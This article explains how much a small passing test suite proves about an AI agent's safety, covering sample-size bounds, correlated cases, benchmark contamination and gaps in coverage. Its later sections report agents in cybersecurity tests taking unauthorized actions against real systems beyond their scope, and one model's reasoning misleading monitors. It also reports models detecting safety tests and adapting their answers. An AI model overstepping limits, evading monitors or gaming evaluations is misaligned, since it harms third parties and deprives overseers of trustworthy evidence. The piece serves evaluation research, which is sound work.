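### Why five trials of 40 cases are not 200 cases

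Running a suite repeatedly shows much less about new requests than about the cases already in it. If the shop runs each of its 40 cases five times and the agent passes all 200 trials, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 1.5 percent, but this bound applies only to the agent's average failure rate on those 40 cases. The owner probably wants to know how often the agent will fail on new requests, and repeated passes on the same case add almost no information about that. If the agent handled every case identically each time, the other 160 trials would add nothing and the bound for new cases would still be 7.2 percent.

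How much the repeats add depends on where the variation comes from. With n cases and T trials of each, the variance of the average score is

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

where σ_b² measures how much the success rate varies between cases, and σ_w² how much results vary between trials of the same case. More trials reduce only the second term, while more cases reduce both. The share of the total variation that lies between cases, ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²), is called the intraclass correlation. In terms of ρ, the nT trials are worth as much as

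nT/(1 + (T − 1)ρ)

separate cases with one trial each.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured ρ, the correlation between trials of the same question, on GAIA, a suite of questions that require reasoning and tools. They ran 64 trials per question. ρ ranged from 0.304, for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, to 0.774, for GPT-5 on the easiest. At the lower value, running 40 cases five times each gives about as much information as running 90 separate cases once, and at the higher value, about as much as running 49. With unlimited trials, these equivalents would rise to at most 132 and 52.

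For a fixed number of trials, the best plan is to run as many different cases as possible, once each. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 trials, where the variance between questions is five times the variance between trials of the same question. Running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68 percent lower than running ten questions 40 times each. However, their formula for the margin of error wrongly divides by the total number of trials, as if all the trials were independent, although they later warn against pooling trials in this way.

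The advice to prefer new cases is based only on the cost of running trials. For an agent, a new case may require building a database and deciding what the right outcome is, while another trial of an existing case needs only computing time, so a few repeats can be worth the money. Miller gives the example of a suite in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

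Running a case repeatedly is also the only way to find out whether the agent handles that request reliably. Broadwater (2026) argues in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* that safety benchmarks neglect this because they usually collect only one to three responses per prompt. In tests with about 90 prompts, Broadwater found that models with similar scores after three responses per prompt could have substantially different failure rates when sampled repeatedly. The repeated tests also included higher temperatures, so the number of responses may not explain the whole difference. A few repeats show little even about one case, since the upper bound on its failure rate is still 45 percent after five passes out of five.

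Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many complete runs of SWE-bench Verified's 500 cases it takes to compare two agents reliably, given the randomness between runs. With the typical variation in their data, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs per agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These runs show only which agent is better on those 500 cases. Scores on a smaller suite vary more between runs. The typical standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 cases would become about 5.3 points on 40 equally variable cases, or about two cases.

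### Rare failures and the limits of a clean result

The zero-failure formula can also be used to find how likely an unsafe agent is to pass every case. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 percent has a 67 percent chance of passing 40 independent cases. With 520 cases, the size of AdvBench, the chance falls to 0.5 percent. If the failure rate is 0.1 percent, the chance is 96 percent with 40 cases and 59 percent with 520.

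Kaur calls such a result a false certification and calculates that keeping its probability below 5 percent takes 299 cases for a failure rate of 1 percent and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1 percent. Of the eight published safety suites Kaur examined, seven have enough cases for the 1 percent rate, but none has enough for the 0.1 percent rate. Kaur works at the research lab of APIsec, a security company, but readers can check the arithmetic by hand rather than rely on the author's neutrality.

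Kaur also asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose the owner is unsure whether the agent's failure rate is p or half of p. The odds between two possibilities change by the ratio of the probabilities that each gives to the observed result. For n passes in n cases, the odds in favor of the higher rate are therefore multiplied by

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ ≈ e^(−np/2)

If an agent passes all 40 cases in a test set, the odds that its failure rate is 1 percent rather than 0.5 percent are multiplied by 0.82. An owner who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 45 percent instead of 50. Halving the odds takes 138 cases, all passed. In general, halving the odds of a failure rate p against a rate of p/2 takes about 1.39/p cases, so the number needed grows without limit as the failure becomes rarer.

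Kaur sets 100,000 cases as the most that anyone could feasibly run. At that size, a clean result can't halve the odds if p is below about 0.0014 percent, or one in 72,000. If the owner wants the odds to fall by a factor of 100, the limit is about one in 11,000. For rarer failures, no feasible benchmark is large enough, and the evidence has to come from somewhere else. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger is this rare, since the true rates of the most serious harms are largely unmeasured. The limit also depends on the standard of proof and the number of cases, but ten times as many cases would only extend it to failures ten times as rare.

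The limit applies when each case triggers the failure only with probability p. A tester who can trigger it more often needs far fewer cases. In Kaur's invented example, a skilled attack campaign would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) is one ninth. If the campaign would instead succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of acceptable ones, its failure would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5. To use this argument, a tester must measure how often the campaign works on a model known to be unsafe. All the attempts in one campaign count as a single trial, because the attacker learns from each before making the next.

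Kaur's results also give clean suites more credit than some critics do. People often assume that one observed failure tells them more than any number of passes. If the question is only whether the failure rate is p or half of p, this is true for rare failures and false for common ones. The odds after exactly one failure in n cases are multiplied by

2 × [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ⁻¹

The two results change the odds by equal amounts, in opposite directions, when p is about 0.69/n. For 40 cases this is 1.7 percent, and for 520 cases it is 0.13 percent. The table shows what each result would do to the shop's odds in favor of the higher failure rate:

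| Possible failure rates | 40 passes | 39 passes and one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% or 0.25% | Divided by 1.1 | Multiplied by 1.8 |
| 1.7% or 0.87% | Divided by 1.4 | Multiplied by 1.4 |
| 5% or 2.5% | Divided by 2.8 | Divided by 1.4 |

In the last row, even a result with one failure favors the lower rate, because an agent that fails 5 percent of the time would fail twice in 40 cases on average. A failure can still matter regardless of these odds because, as Kaur notes, a failure that the tester can reproduce proves that the model is capable of the behavior, while no number of passes can prove that it isn't.

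A suite can also be large enough to put an upper limit on one agent's failure rate but too small to compare two agents. Kaur estimates that detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1 to 0.5 percent with 80 percent probability would take about 3,679 prompts per model. AdvBench is large enough to make a false certification unlikely at a 1 percent failure rate, but it has only a 22.6 percent chance of detecting that drop.

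### When a small suite is enough

Anthropic's advice to start with 20 to 50 cases is reasonable for the early development of an agent, when a single change often has a large and obvious effect. According to the table of comparisons above, about 30 cases can reveal a 30-point improvement. Anthropic also recommends drawing the cases from real failures, which gives the agent more room to improve than it has on the shop's suite. It says more mature agents may need larger and harder suites, because changes have smaller effects. The shop's agent has already reached that stage on its own cases.

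Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, give a separate answer for each stage of the work. The first stage is reading transcripts of real sessions to find out how the application fails. They recommend reviewing at least 100 varied transcripts, with the developer reading the first 30 without AI suggestions, and continuing for as long as new transcripts reveal new failure modes. If the transcripts were a random sample, 30 would have about a 96 percent chance of including a failure mode that affects a tenth of sessions. A hundred would have about the same chance of including one that affects 3 percent, but only a 63 percent chance of including one that affects 1 percent. A sample of 100 is therefore enough to find the common problems, but finding no new failure modes in the last few transcripts doesn't show that there are no rare ones.

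The next stage is to build graders. If code can check a rule, such as whether a tool call has the right arguments, Husain and Shankar consider a few examples enough if they include a pass and a fail for every condition and cover the important edge cases. Such a check gives the same verdict each time, so more examples of the same kind would add little. A language model judge needs 100 to 200 expert-labeled examples per failure mode. Husain and Shankar suggest reserving 40 to 45 percent of these for a final test, if possible with 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 fails. That is enough to reject a poor judge but not to measure a good one precisely. If the judge misses four of 40 known failures, the Wilson interval for its miss rate runs from 4 to 23 percent.

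The last stage is a set of cases to rerun whenever the application changes. Husain and Shankar say that such sets often grow to 100 cases or more, but they base the size on coverage. The set should include every important workflow and every known failure, and stay cheap enough to run often. If someone discovers that the shop's agent confuses two customers with the same name, for example, the shop could immediately add a case for it. One case is enough to test that situation in every future run, but estimating how often the agent confuses such customers would take many more.

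## Cases that repeat each other and suites the agent was tuned on

The invented shop's 40 passes give an upper bound of 7.2 percent only if each case is a separate draw and nobody used the cases to build or choose the agent. Real suites often break both conditions, and then the number of cases overstates the evidence.

### Thirty-two cases from four templates

Suppose the shop's owner wrote the 32 allowed refunds from four templates, eight cases from each, and changed only the customer's name, the product and the dates. An agent that can refund a kettle can probably refund a toaster under the same conditions, so the second pass adds little to the first. Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people in one household. They correct for it with the design effect:

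1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases per group, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how closely the results of two cases in the same group agree. At ρ = 0, their results are no more alike than those of any other two cases, and at ρ = 1, the whole group passes or fails together. The effective sample size is the number of cases divided by the design effect. With m = 8 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 4.5, so the 32 cases carry as much information as 32/4.5, or about 7, independent ones. This is the same formula used for repeated trials, with templates rather than cases as the groups.

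Writing more variants of the same templates barely helps. At ρ = 0.5, four templates are worth at most eight independent cases, however many variants each has. Two cases from each of 16 templates would be worth about 21. Even weak correlation matters when groups are large. Kaur calculates that 25 cases per template with a ρ of only 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4.

The effective sample size is an approximation. It describes how much an average score varies, and the probability of a completely clean result follows a different formula. Kaur therefore advises against putting it into the exact bound and recommends a beta-binomial model. This model gives each template its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and treats the cases within a template as independent draws at that rate. For ρ = 0.5 and an average failure rate p, the probability that all m cases from one template pass is

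(1 − p)(1 − p/2)(1 − p/3) … (1 − p/m)

For four templates, the owner raises this to the fourth power. An agent that fails 5 percent of the time has a 19 percent chance of passing all 32 cases if they are independent, but a 58 percent chance if they come from four templates. The upper bound on the failure rate for allowed refunds rises from 8.9 to about 25 percent. Putting 7 cases into the zero-failure formula would have given 35 percent, which overstates the increase.

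### How alike real cases are

Qiu measured ρ for two kinds of groups. One was problems made from the same template in GSM-Symbolic, a suite of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants with different names and numbers. For a small mathematics model, ρ was about 0.74. With 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when they came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, an ordinary 95 percent interval contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

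The other groups were the code repositories in SWE-bench Verified. There ρ was only about 0.04, and it fell to 0.012 after Qiu controlled for task difficulty. An agent's results on two bugs in the same project are therefore much less correlated than its results on two versions of the same arithmetic problem. Five tasks from each of eight repositories gave a score about as stable as 40 tasks picked at random. The textbook formula predicts a slightly less stable score because it assumes an unlimited number of repositories. Only ten repositories had at least five tasks, so each draw of eight included most of them.

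A tester can't guess ρ by looking at the cases, and a suite with few groups contains little information about it. Qiu tried to correct the intervals by resampling whole repositories. For 40 tasks from two repositories, the intervals contained the true score 53 percent of the time, and for 40 tasks from one repository they never did. Estimating ρ from earlier agents' results worked much better, and three agents were nearly as useful as ten. The shop can't estimate ρ from its own 40 passes because they contain no variation. Its owner could use results from an older version of the agent that failed some cases, though ρ differs between agents.

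Generated suites can grow very large without providing much more information. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) turned 118 expert rules about industrial equipment into 6,690 multiple-choice questions. They calculate that these provide as much information as about 130 independent questions, only slightly more than the number of rules. DiagnosticIQ tests models rather than agents, but a developer who asks a language model for 500 variations on ten customer complaints runs the same risk. Cases written by one model, or from one prompt, may also resemble each other even without a common template.

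Cases that seem unrelated can still fail together because they share an environment. Anthropic gives the example of several trials that share limited memory and fail when it runs out. If the shop's test database stops responding for a minute, every case running then fails, so ten failures may have one cause.

The same correction applies to graders. Asking a language model for ten verdicts on one answer may not cancel out its mistakes, because a model that misreads an answer once will usually misread it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten such ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, depending on the model and prompt.

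### Counting prompts or responses

A failure rate also depends on what counts as one test. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which describes the model and its safety tests. The card reports that the model's responses to four of 328 held-out prompts were judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If each prompt counts as one test, the failure rate is 1.2 percent, with an exact 95 percent confidence interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent.

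But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Dividing the four flagged prompts by 1,640 responses would mix two units and make the failure rate look five times lower, at 0.24 percent. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, there were between 4 and 20 bad responses, or 0.24 to 1.2 percent of all responses. The card doesn't give the number, but says that one of the flagged prompts disrupted the model in about half of its responses, which suggests that the five responses to a prompt were far from independent.

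Kaur considers the rate per response the relevant one for deployment, because users receive responses. That is right for an ordinary user who asks once, but an attacker can ask five times and keep the worst answer, so the rate per prompt may be more relevant for attacks. Either rate is legitimate if the developer names the unit and uses it in both the numerator and the denominator.

### Why the winner's score is too high

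Even 40 independent cases lose some of their value once the owner uses them to choose the agent. Suppose the owner tries ten versions of the agent's instructions, all with a true failure rate of 5 percent, and keeps the one with the best score. Chance can move each version's score above or below 95 percent, so the highest of the ten is probably above it. On new cases, the chosen version's expected score is still 95 percent.

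| Versions tried | Chance that at least one passes all 40 cases | Average score of the best version | Its true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 95.0% | 95% |
| 5 | 50% | 98.5% | 95% |
| 10 | 75% | 99.4% | 95% |
| 20 | 94% | 99.8% | 95% |

The usual name for this is the winner's curse. It also makes the upper bound too low. If ten versions all failed 7.2 percent of the time, the chance that at least one passed all 40 cases would be 40 percent, not 5. To bring that chance down to 5 percent, the owner would have to raise the bound to 12.4 percent.

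These figures assume that the versions' results are independent, but versions of one agent tend to fail the same cases, which makes the effect smaller. When the versions really differ in quality, the one with the best score is still a sensible choice, although its score overstates its quality.

This effect appears even when there are few candidates to choose from. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes a project that repeatedly edited an agent's harness to improve it, with two candidates in each round. In three of the rounds, the harnesses it kept had scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323, but they scored only 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when the researchers measured them again. A lucky score also makes a harmless next edit look like a step backwards, because that edit has to beat it. The researchers now measure every accepted harness again before they judge the next candidate. This removes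 the luck of a particular run, but a harness can still benefit from which cases were drawn if the cases stay the same.

A larger suite reduces the effect of luck on scores, but it doesn't make it safe to keep selecting changes by those scores indefinitely. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), a study of agents that improve themselves against a benchmark, one method adopted 71 false improvements even with 10,000 test items.

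Besides choosing among finished versions, developers usually read the failures, change the agent and rerun the suite until everything passes. The shop's owner would then have reported 40 passes eventually, almost regardless of how the agent handles other requests, so the result is poor evidence of how it handles them. How poor depends on whether the repairs also help with customers outside the suite. Telling the agent to check the delivery date before every refund will help with them, but telling it to refuse when a customer called Schmidt wants to return a kettle will not.

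*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), which discusses AI agents that do machine-learning research, cites an analysis of many competitions that found little evidence of substantial overfitting, although the entrants had reused the same test sets. One explanation is that successful strategies tend to be simple. The paper also cites a proposal by Arora and Zhang to judge the risk by how much information it takes to describe a model to an expert who hasn't seen the test. By that standard, a one-line change to the shop's prompt can't contain the details of 40 cases, but three pages of exceptions could. The worst case in theory can therefore happen, but careful developers making small, general changes are probably some way from it.

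### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

An agent can become fitted to a suite even if nobody deliberately tuned it on the cases. If the cases are public, the model's training data may include them, which researchers call contamination.

SWE-bench Verified was at risk of contamination from the start because its problems come from popular open-source projects. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) rated that risk as high and noted that half of the problems dated from 2020 or earlier. Eight months later, in February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the suite, and advised other developers to stop too. OpenAI had helped create the suite in 2024, with three experts checking every problem.

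It gave two reasons, the first of which was bad grading. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each. In 59.4 percent of them, or about 82, the tests or the description had serious faults. Some tests required a function name that wasn't in the description, and others checked for features it didn't specify. Even if the 362 unaudited problems are all sound, about 16 percent of the suite is faulty. Brand and Denain had estimated 5 to 10 percent.

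The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter that the task didn't specify, and the model's reasoning contained information about that parameter from a later version of Django. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

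The two faults are worse together because an agent can hardly pass the faulty problems without knowing their hidden requirements. An agent that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 faulty ones would score about 84 percent, and the best published score was already 80.9 percent. Much of the remaining progress would have had to come from the faulty problems, so a higher score might reflect better memory rather than better skill. OpenAI's evidence doesn't show how many points contamination added to any model's score, and a model that can recite some fixes may still solve most problems without relying on memory. But a suite is not much use for comparing the best agents if nobody can tell which solutions were memorized. During its own runs, Epoch AI deletes each project's later history and blocks internet access, which keeps an agent from looking up a fix but doesn't remove any it memorized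 in training.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because its checks had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there. The best models' score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then estimated, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, agents must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those passes don't indicate contamination, because one of the faults was tests that accept incomplete fixes. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish its audits and leakage checks, with a second score on any cleaner subset.

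### Held-out cases, and what they cost

The standard protection is to keep some cases away from everyone who tunes the agent and run them only after tuning ends. The held-out score is trustworthy because nobody could tune the agent to raise it. This check need not take much computing. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a check on 64 unused items took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the search had used. The study recommends publishing the held-out score and its standard error next to the score used for selection.

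Small held-out sets give unbiased but imprecise estimates. With a success rate around 80 percent, the standard error on 64 items is 5 points, so a set of that size can reveal only a large overstatement of the agent's success rate. If the shop reserved 20 cases, a version with a 5 percent failure rate would pass all of them 36 percent of the time. The developers also can't learn from the cases they reserve.

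The shop should hold back whole templates instead of two variants from each, or the agent's developers will have seen near-copies of the held-out cases. Qiu made this mistake at first by dividing the mathematics problems within each difficulty level. Most of the original questions behind the smaller part then also appeared in the larger part, in different versions. The main finding held under a proper split, but the first split had made a secondary result look better than it should have.

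Once the owner reads a failure on a held-out case and fixes it, that case belongs to the development set. One response is to limit what developers see, for example by showing them only an overall score, and only when it beats the previous record. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) tested such restrictions against an attacker. The attacker could inflate its score more with feedback on separate tasks than with a single overall score, so showing less helps. But even with restricted feedback, the attacker could rank first on the reused test without ranking first on fresh cases. An honest developer poses much less risk than an attacker, and restricted feedback makes it harder to find out what went wrong.

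Fresh cases avoid the problem. The shop could take a new batch from each month's conversations, score the agent on it once and then move the batch into the development set. A model can't have trained on conversations that hadn't happened yet, and the cases keep up with what customers ask. But this takes steady work, and scores also move because the cases changed. To tell whether a new score comes from the agent or the cases, the owner has to run the old version on the new batch too.

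For public benchmarks, OpenAI recommends privately written tasks, password protection and marker strings that help developers filter test material out of training data. Kaur would give the held-out collections to independent bodies. But outsiders can't inspect hidden tests for the kind of faults OpenAI found in public ones.

Developers keep a regression suite so that they can tune the agent on it. A pass there means that known problems have stayed fixed, even if somebody tuned the agent on the cases. But the suite's pass rate is misleading when the owner quotes it as the agent's success rate with new customers.

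Tuning on a regression case can still produce a repair that works only for that case, and near-copies of the case can reveal this. After fixing the agent's confusion between two customers called Anna Schmidt, the owner can run a few variants with other names and requests, none of them seen by the person who made the repair. These variants add almost nothing to the effective sample size, but if the agent fails them, the repair was too narrow.

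## From "it passed" to "it is safe": the premises of the argument

The owner of the invented shop would like to go from "the agent passed all 40 cases" to "the agent is safe to use with real customers and real money". That step relies on seven premises:

1. The suite has enough independent cases to rule out the failure rates that matter.
2. The cases are like the situations the agent will meet in use, attacks included.
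3. Every serious failure mode has at least one case that could trigger it.
4. The grader would notice the harm if it happened.
5. The agent in the test has the same model, instructions, tools and safeguards as the agent in use.
6. The agent behaves the same way in a test as it does in use.
7. At the expected volume of use, the remaining failures would do little enough harm.

The shop's suite falls short on the first two premises. Its 40 passes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 7.2 percent, and out-of-policy requests make up 5 percent of its cases but an assumed 30 percent of real use. Adding more cases of the same kind would not establish any of the other five premises.

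An agent can be safe even if some of these premises are false, but then the pass gives little reason to believe it is. An argument can also be weak even though every premise looks plausible, because small doubts add up. If each of the seven premises had a 90 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all of them were true would be only 48 percent. Real premises are related, and most are true to some degree, so this is not a sound way to calculate a safety score.

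### Which failures published suites look for

A developer might hope that published safety suites cover the failure modes. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 suites that appeared between April 2023 and March 2026. It sorts the risks into ten categories and records which ones each suite was designed to test and which it only touched on.

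Nine suites focus on the risks of several agents working together, and seven on attacks or faults involving an agent's memory. None focuses on robustness failures, which include acting on invented information, small errors that grow over many steps, and behaving safely with one wording of a request but not another, though seven suites touch on them. The counts are approximate because one author assigned the categories and three language models checked for mistakes, but no second person repeated the work. Even if one or two of the suites that touch on robustness were counted as focusing on it, it would still be among the least tested risks.

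A category with many suites can also have gaps. The six suites devoted to memory all test attacks, such as planting false information for the agent to find later. None tests what happens when the harness loses a safety rule. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so in long conversations the harness replaces older messages with a summary. If the summary leaves out "ask before you pay", the agent may stop asking, even with no attacker. Li and colleagues point to real incidents of this kind. The shop's 40 short conversations would all end before the harness had anything to summarize.

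Of the 40 suites, 24 report how safely the agents behaved but not whether they were still useful, and only one explicitly tests for over-refusal.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks for AI systems in general. Of these, 170 (81 percent) test only known risks with triggers fixed in advance, such as a list of prompts that have caused earlier models to fail. Another 33 search for new forms of known risks. Five test for problems that other machine-learning researchers have documented but safety testers usually ignore, such as worse performance on unfamiliar data. Only two look for unforeseen behavior. Only 72 of the 210 state which risks they leave out.

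The 81 percent is not a defect in itself. A grader needs a definition of failure, so most fixed suites will test for failures that someone has already thought of, and a regression suite should. But a pass on such a suite can't show that every serious failure mode has a case. SafeAudit generated cases that exposed unsafe behavior three established safety suites had missed, and nobody has a complete list of failures to check against. A tester can justifiably claim only that the suite covers every serious failure on a stated list.

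### What it means when safety suites disagree

Li and colleagues also tested 12 models on four of the suites. In AgentHarm, the user asks for something harmful. AgentDojo and InjecAgent hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email, which is called prompt injection. ODCV-Bench gives the agent a performance target that tempts it to break a rule. The table shows the share of unsafe results for four of the models:

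| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. To measure agreement across all four suites, the researchers used Kendall's W. Each suite ranks the models from safest to least safe, and each model's ranks are added up. If the suites agree, some models have very low totals and others very high ones. If they don't, the totals are all close to the average. With m suites and n models,

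W = 12S/(m²(n³ − n))

where S is the sum of the squared differences between the models' totals and the average total. W is 1 if all the suites give the same ranking and 0 if every model has the same total. Unrelated rankings give an average of 1/m, or 0.25 for four suites.

Li and colleagues report W = 0.10 for the 11 models with complete results, with p = 0.94, meaning that unrelated rankings would show at least this much agreement 94 percent of the time. One of the four rankings carries almost no information because ten of the 11 models tied at zero on InjecAgent, so the result depends on how ties are treated. If tied models share a rank and the formula corrects for ties, the published scores give a W of about 0.19. That is still below 0.25, so the finding of no agreement stands. It doesn't prove that the risks are unrelated, because a test on 11 models could easily miss a weak relationship.

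Because the suites disagree, a good result on one of them can't be used as evidence about the risks that the others test. The disagreement doesn't prove that any of the suites is bad. Two suites can rank models differently without either being wrong, because they may test different behaviors. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests from its user may still obey instructions hidden in an email.

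Disagreement between two tests of the same risk is more worrying. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection, yet Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell for every attack in AgentDojo and none of the 50 in InjecAgent. Li and colleagues attribute the AgentDojo result to highly capable agents following all instructions, including injected ones. That doesn't explain why the same models ignored every injected instruction in InjecAgent, where the researchers had used the stronger version of the attacks. Li and colleagues also say that the models rank similarly across AgentDojo's work settings, such as banking and travel, but this doesn't rule out a fault that all the settings share. Someone would have to read the transcripts before either number could be used to estimate how these models handle injected instructions.

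### Harm that the grader wasn't looking for

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network to measure whether they could solve it, for example by finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations on the internet. AISI found no resulting harm.

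A score for solving the challenge does not record such actions. AISI had no monitor for the evaluation as it ran, and discovered them because its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff then stopped the runs and reviewed all 122 using automated scans and expert readers. AISI is also auditing its past evaluations for similar behavior, which the old scores can't reveal.

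The overall rate was 8 percent, but it differed widely between models. Nine of the ten runs came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 runs in total. One came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which made 35, and none came from the other five models, which made 44 between them. The runs weren't independent, because some agents found and reused material that an earlier agent had left online. An ordinary confidence interval around nine in 43 would therefore be too narrow.

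On July 30, Anthropic reported that a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In September, it published an assessment explaining that the scan had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

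The company had not checked most of these tests closely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes real-time monitoring of some high-risk evaluations, but the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The largest gap in monitoring was in tests run by outside partners. A reviewer who reads a random tenth of the transcripts has a 90 percent chance of missing a single bad run.

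A search can also find nothing because its grader misses the failure. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the most worrying of the four incidents, the one involving Mythos 5. The model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitors judged that no real harm was taking place.

The four incidents comprised only seven runs among hundreds of millions of transcripts, but the behavior was common in the situation that triggered it. When Anthropic recreated a faulty exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time. One suitable test case would probably have revealed the problem before release. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated and had no solution within its scope,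 and its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehavior this severe.

Milder signs had already appeared. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had recklessly searched for users' credentials, and Anthropic had described such behavior in its published safety reports. So a developer can know about a failure mode and still underestimate how much harm it can do.

For the shop, using a grader that misses some failures has the same effect as using fewer cases. If the grader caught only half of the wrong payments, the chance that 14 out-of-policy cases would reveal the refund fault would drop from 95 percent to about 77 percent.

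### When the tested agent isn't the one in use

AISI and Anthropic both ran these tests without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure what the models could do. AISI also deliberately allowed internet access. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer would meet such behavior. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

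A mismatch can also make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose the shop's test system limits refunds to $50, and the real payment tool has no limit. The agent could not have made a $5,000 mistake in any of its 40 cases. Li and colleagues classify 26 of their 40 suites as giving agents only a fixed, limited set of tools, so a good result on those suites may reflect a lack of opportunity to do harm.

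An agent may also be too incompetent to do harm. In WASP, a suite of attacks on web-browsing agents, attacks partly succeeded in up to 86 percent of cases, but the agents often couldn't complete what the attacker wanted. The WASP paper calls this "security by incompetence". A routine upgrade to a better model can remove that protection and turn a harmless weakness into a serious one.

Test environments are often simplified too. Li and colleagues classify 34 of the 40 suites as sandboxed, meaning that the agent works with tools in an isolated imitation of the real setting. Four suites run real tools in containers (closed-off software environments), and one uses live systems. In the remaining suite, a language model simulates the tools' replies.

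Li and colleagues argue that more realistic suites report more unsafe behavior, but their main comparison is weak. OpenAgentSafety, which uses real tools, reports unsafe behavior in 50 to 86 percent of the tasks where safety was at stake. ToolEmu, which uses simulated tools, reports failures in 23.9 percent. The ToolEmu figure is for the safest agent in that study, and the two suites used different tasks and agents. Measuring how much realism matters would require running the same agents on the same tasks in both kinds of environment.

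Sometimes the testers don't know the real conditions. In the Anthropic incidents, the prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it had to go beyond its task to solve the challenge. The final score did not show either error.

### Models that recognize a test

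Even a perfect copy of the agent may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Researchers call the ability to recognize tests evaluation awareness. In December 2026, OpenAI said that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them and may then give the answers that evaluators expect (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026, summarizing reporting by the news site The Decoder). The company also monitors models during training and internal use, and runs automated agents that look for misbehavior. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research group Neo Research found evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

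A model can behave worse when it recognizes a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared safety tests with similar decisions in real use, such as what an agent does when it comes across a warning or a restriction during a long task. All six models in the study made the right decision less often in the tests.

Their explanation is that a model's behavior depends on what it thinks the test is for. For instance, an agent that thinks a test measures persistence may ignore a warning that it would heed in ordinary work. In an experiment, telling the agent only that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it the correct purpose shifted its results substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose shifted them substantially in the opposite direction. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a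 wrong purpose.

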